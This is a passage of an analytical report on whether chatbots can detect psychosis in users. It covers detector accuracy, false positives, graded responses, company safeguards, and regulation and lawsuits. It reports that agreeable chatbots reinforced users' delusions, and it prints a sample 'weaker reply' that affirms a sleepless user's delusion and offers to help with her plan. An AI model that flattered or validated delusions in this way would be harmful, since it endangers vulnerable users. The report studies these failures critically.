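positive predictive value = 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9%

About one flag in 17 is right. Among a billion users, the detector would raise ten million false alarms a week.

The result is much worse if the aim is to find new illness. At the average rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year, about 5,100 of a billion users would begin a first episode each week. The detector would flag about 4,600 of them, along with ten million other users, so about one flag in 2,200 would be correct. If half of those 4,600 people had a psychiatric history, only about one flag in 4,300 would identify a first episode in someone without such a history.

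That test is harsh because an episode lasts longer than a week. If people typically wait 58 days for treatment, about 42,000 of the billion users are in an untreated first episode at any time, and one flag in 260 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 38 in every million unaffected users a week, rather than 10,000.

Checking each message separately makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a healthy person's messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Heavy users would then get the most flags even if they were no more likely to be ill.

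### Combining signals over time

Waiting for a second flag can make detection much more accurate. In the example with a million users, 567 of the 700 affected people would be flagged two weeks in a row. If the detector's errors in the second week were unrelated to those in the first, only 100 unaffected people would be flagged twice, and 85% of the double flags would be right.

But the errors would be related, because a man who writes about prophecies for his novel this week will probably do so next week. If half of the wrongly flagged people were flagged again, about 5,000 unaffected people would have two flags, and only 10% of the people flagged twice would be affected.

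The table shows the positive predictive value for three possible targets, using the same detector and a billion users.

| Target | Number of people | One flag | Two flags, independent errors | Two flags, half of errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 700,000 | 5.9% | 85% | 10% |
| Untreated first episode | 42,000 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.7% |
| First episode that began that week | 5,100 | 0.05% | 4% | 0.08% |

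A second signal is most useful if people wrongly flagged by the first rarely show it. The novelist may write about prophecies every week, but he is unlikely to mention four nights without sleep. Suppose half of the affected people and 1% of the wrongly flagged people mention such sleep loss. If the detector required both signals, 76% of its flags would be correct, but it would find only 45% of the affected people.

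### What researchers and companies have measured

The figures of 90% and 99% are assumptions. The post in which OpenAI published its 0.07% estimate gives neither a sensitivity nor a specificity.

The percentages in that post concern the quality of the chatbot's replies, not how often the system is right about who is unwell. In OpenAI's automated tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was good 71% to 77% of the time.

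Independent tests suggest a specificity of 99% may be too high. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested were good at detecting whether a recording contained a delusion, but worse at identifying its type. With a brief instruction, 52% to 60% of the types they assigned were correct. Detailed definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised this to 67% to 75%. Among ordinary users, who rarely have delusions, a larger share of the assigned types would probably be wrong.

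Moore and colleagues used a language model to label real chat logs. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters, even though the researchers had set its cut-offs to keep false positives down.

Precise definitions also help human raters. When Sterna and colleagues first asked four raters whether a chatbot had told its user to disengage, the raters hardly agreed (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). After the researchers wrote a stricter definition, two coders agreed on 95% of a sample of replies. A company that wants consistent judgements about delusions would need rules at least as precise.

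The most useful study would run a detector on a random sample of ordinary users, then have clinicians interview some of the people it flagged and some it did not, without knowing who had been flagged. Without such a study, a company can know how many users its system flags but not how many of those users are ill.

### Who would be flagged by mistake

A detector is likely to flag some novelists and role-players by mistake, because their messages can contain every sign of a delusion except belief. It is also likely to flag some religious users by mistake. A woman who writes that God told her to change jobs may belong to a church where many people talk that way. The detector may not account for her church's norms, especially if its developers tested it mainly on American users.

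Some unusual theories are correct. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could cause stomach disease, which most specialists doubted. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A detector that checked for a grand theory, dismissal of critics and a risky plan might well have flagged him.

The most dangerous mistake may be to treat people who really are being watched as paranoid. A woman whose former partner has put spyware on her phone will write messages much like those of someone with paranoia. If a chatbot attributes her fear to stress, she may not check the phone.

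Wrongly flagged users may stop trusting the chatbot or start hiding things from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that the company's mental health precautions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Being flagged for possible psychosis also carries more stigma than being flagged for stress, and a leaked record of such a flag could do lasting damage.

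Detection reduces privacy even for people it never flags, because the system has to scan their messages too. Human review would reduce errors, but it would let strangers read intimate conversations and could not cover every flag. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 10.6 million weekly flags in the first example, the company would need about 44,000 of them working full time.

People who are ill can be harmed as well. If a man believes a technology company is monitoring him, a message that its systems have noticed his behaviour will confirm part of his belief.

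### Matching the response to the certainty

A company can still act on weak evidence if the action is mild. The table sets out a graded response, but its thresholds are judgements because no trial has compared them.

| Step | Certainty of illness needed | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Do not confirm the belief | None | The chatbot becomes cold, or refuses harmless fiction |
| Acknowledge the feeling | None | The user takes sympathy for agreement |
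| Offer ordinary explanations | Low: one odd belief that seems sincere | The user argues back, or a real threat goes unchecked |
| Ask about sleep and trusted people | Low: one flag is enough | The questions feel intrusive |
| Suggest a break | Moderate: several signs, or a very long session | An isolated user loses their only company |
| Point to care | Moderate: several signs that persist | The user feels insulted or ignores it |
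| Involve another person | High, plus a credible risk of serious harm | The user loses privacy and becomes more suspicious |

The first two steps need no detector because they suit healthy users too. In experiments, agreeable chatbots made ordinary people more certain that they were right in a quarrel. This gives some reason to expect that withholding agreement would help, but nobody has tested it on people who are becoming psychotic. Sympathy also has to be specific. For example, a chatbot can tell a man that his fear sounds exhausting without saying that anyone is following him.

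The experiment in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories gives some support for offering ordinary explanations. The effect could be smaller in people prone to delusions, who have trouble taking in contrary evidence. Therapists who treat delusions usually explore other explanations with the patient rather than insist that the patient is wrong, and a chatbot could do the same.

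Questions about sleep and friends are useful even when the flag is wrong, since many healthy people sleep badly or feel lonely. The answers can also provide the second signal, which would otherwise appear only if the user brought it up.

Little evidence supports the common advice to take a break. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend but did not test break prompts and sleep reminders for people who use chatbots intensively. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore break messages and crisis hotlines. An abrupt suggestion to stop might also feel like rejection to someone with few friends.

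Chatbots that advise a break differ in how much emotional support they give alongside that advice. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, three Claude models regularly advised a break. Once they had recognised the man's symptoms, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no emotional support, scoring about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 3, while Opus 4.5 scored 2.4. The raters agreed poorly about support, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that a chatbot can comfort people while encouraging them to take a break.

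A referral is more likely to work if it fits the person. A suicide hotline may seem irrelevant to a man who feels magnificent and believes he has been chosen to save Europe. Someone in that state rarely thinks they are ill, but may accept that five nights without sleep is a reason to see a doctor.

Whether to involve someone else should depend mainly on danger. A settled delusion that a chatbot is conscious may call for treatment, but it isn't an emergency. A plan to confront a neighbour with a knife is an emergency, even if the person turns out not to be psychotic.

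### A weaker and a better reply

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night: "I haven't slept since Tuesday and I've never been so clear. The supermarket keeps playing songs about my life. They want me at the airport tonight. You see it too, don't you?"

A weaker reply would be: "I do see it. You're picking up on something most people would miss. Tell me which songs they played, and we can work out what is waiting for you at the airport."

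A better reply would be, "I don't think the songs are about you. Shops repeat their playlists, and after days without sleep a coincidence can feel like a message. It must feel very intense, though, and I'm worried about how long you've been awake. Please don't go to the airport tonight. Is there someone you trust who could come over or talk on the phone now? Feeling this clear on no sleep can be a sign of illness, so please speak to a doctor today, even if you feel well. If you think you might get hurt, please call emergency services."

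The weaker reply confirms the belief, flatters her and offers to develop the plan. The better one answers her question directly, gives an ordinary explanation she can check, and asks her to put off the one action that could hurt her. It also explains why she should see a doctor, without diagnosing psychosis. These steps are justified because she mentioned an odd belief, lost sleep, high energy and an immediate plan in a single message. They would be clearly excessive if she had only said that a song reminded her of her wedding.

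OpenAI published an example in which a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply denies that this is possible, suggests calming exercises, and recommends contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line. These are sensible choices, but the reply is long for someone in a panic, and near the end it includes the line "Let's keep talking". If a user already talks to ChatGPT for most of the night, that invitation could undermine the advice to contact a person. OpenAI reports that clinicians preferred its newer model's replies, but does not report whether users felt or did better after reading them.

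### What companies do

OpenAI has published more about its safeguards than about the accuracy of its detector. Since 2025 it has told its models not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, and shown reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It now also tests models on simulated long conversations about mental health, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

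Two newer features are closer to what detecting psychosis would require, but OpenAI built both for other emergencies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In its internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which is mild evidence that they can be used without making ChatGPT worse for everyone else.

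Summaries of this kind could record that a user's doubts about a strange belief were fading, but OpenAI limited the feature to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It named biology and cyber safety as possible extensions and did not mention delusions.

The other feature lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the chosen person must first accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case, ideally within an hour. The contact then receives a short message that gives the general reason but doesn't include a transcript.

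This design avoids several of the problems a false flag can cause, because the user agrees in advance, chooses the contact and can withdraw at any time. It might also work for psychosis if people chose a contact while they were well. But someone who has never been ill has little reason to sign up, and a person who becomes paranoid about their sister can remove her as their contact.

Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end a conversation. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did so on the last day, when the man's messages were at their most psychotic. The researchers note that Anthropic introduced the feature to protect the model's welfare rather than the user's. Ending the chat stops the model from reinforcing a delusion, but it also leaves the person alone while still delusional.

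### What the law requires

American state laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and on making clear that the chatbot is a machine. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, to refer users to crisis services, and to remind them at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal content and to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue. Neither law requires companies to look for delusions, and how far they cover general assistants is debatable, because both define a companion chatbot by its ability to sustain a relationship with the user.

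China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed broader duties in draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These duties would cover some people with psychosis, but they would also require far more monitoring of everyone else.

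General consumer law may matter more in the United States. State attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies in December that existing laws require them to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products and refrain from deceptive practices. They made 16 demands, including safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, and recalls of products whose harmful outputs a company cannot stop. They also wanted companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs.

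The attorneys general's letter is mainly about what chatbots write. It defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, which covers many ordinary errors. The attorneys general asked for a policy on when to report conversations to doctors, police or parents, but only for conversations involving illegal drug use, threats of violence or self-harm. They also warned that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal, which could make a company reluctant to do more than suggest seeing a doctor. They said chatbots have harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", but they relied largely on press reports, which cannot rule out a hidden vulnerability.

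In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of hiding serious risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each filed in its own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical.

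Eight states suing OpenAI argue that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, among other harms (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa also alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

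These are consumer protection cases, so much will depend on what OpenAI told the public about safety. Iowa, for example, accuses it of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A state might win by showing that the company misled people about known risks, without proving that ChatGPT can cause psychosis in a healthy person.
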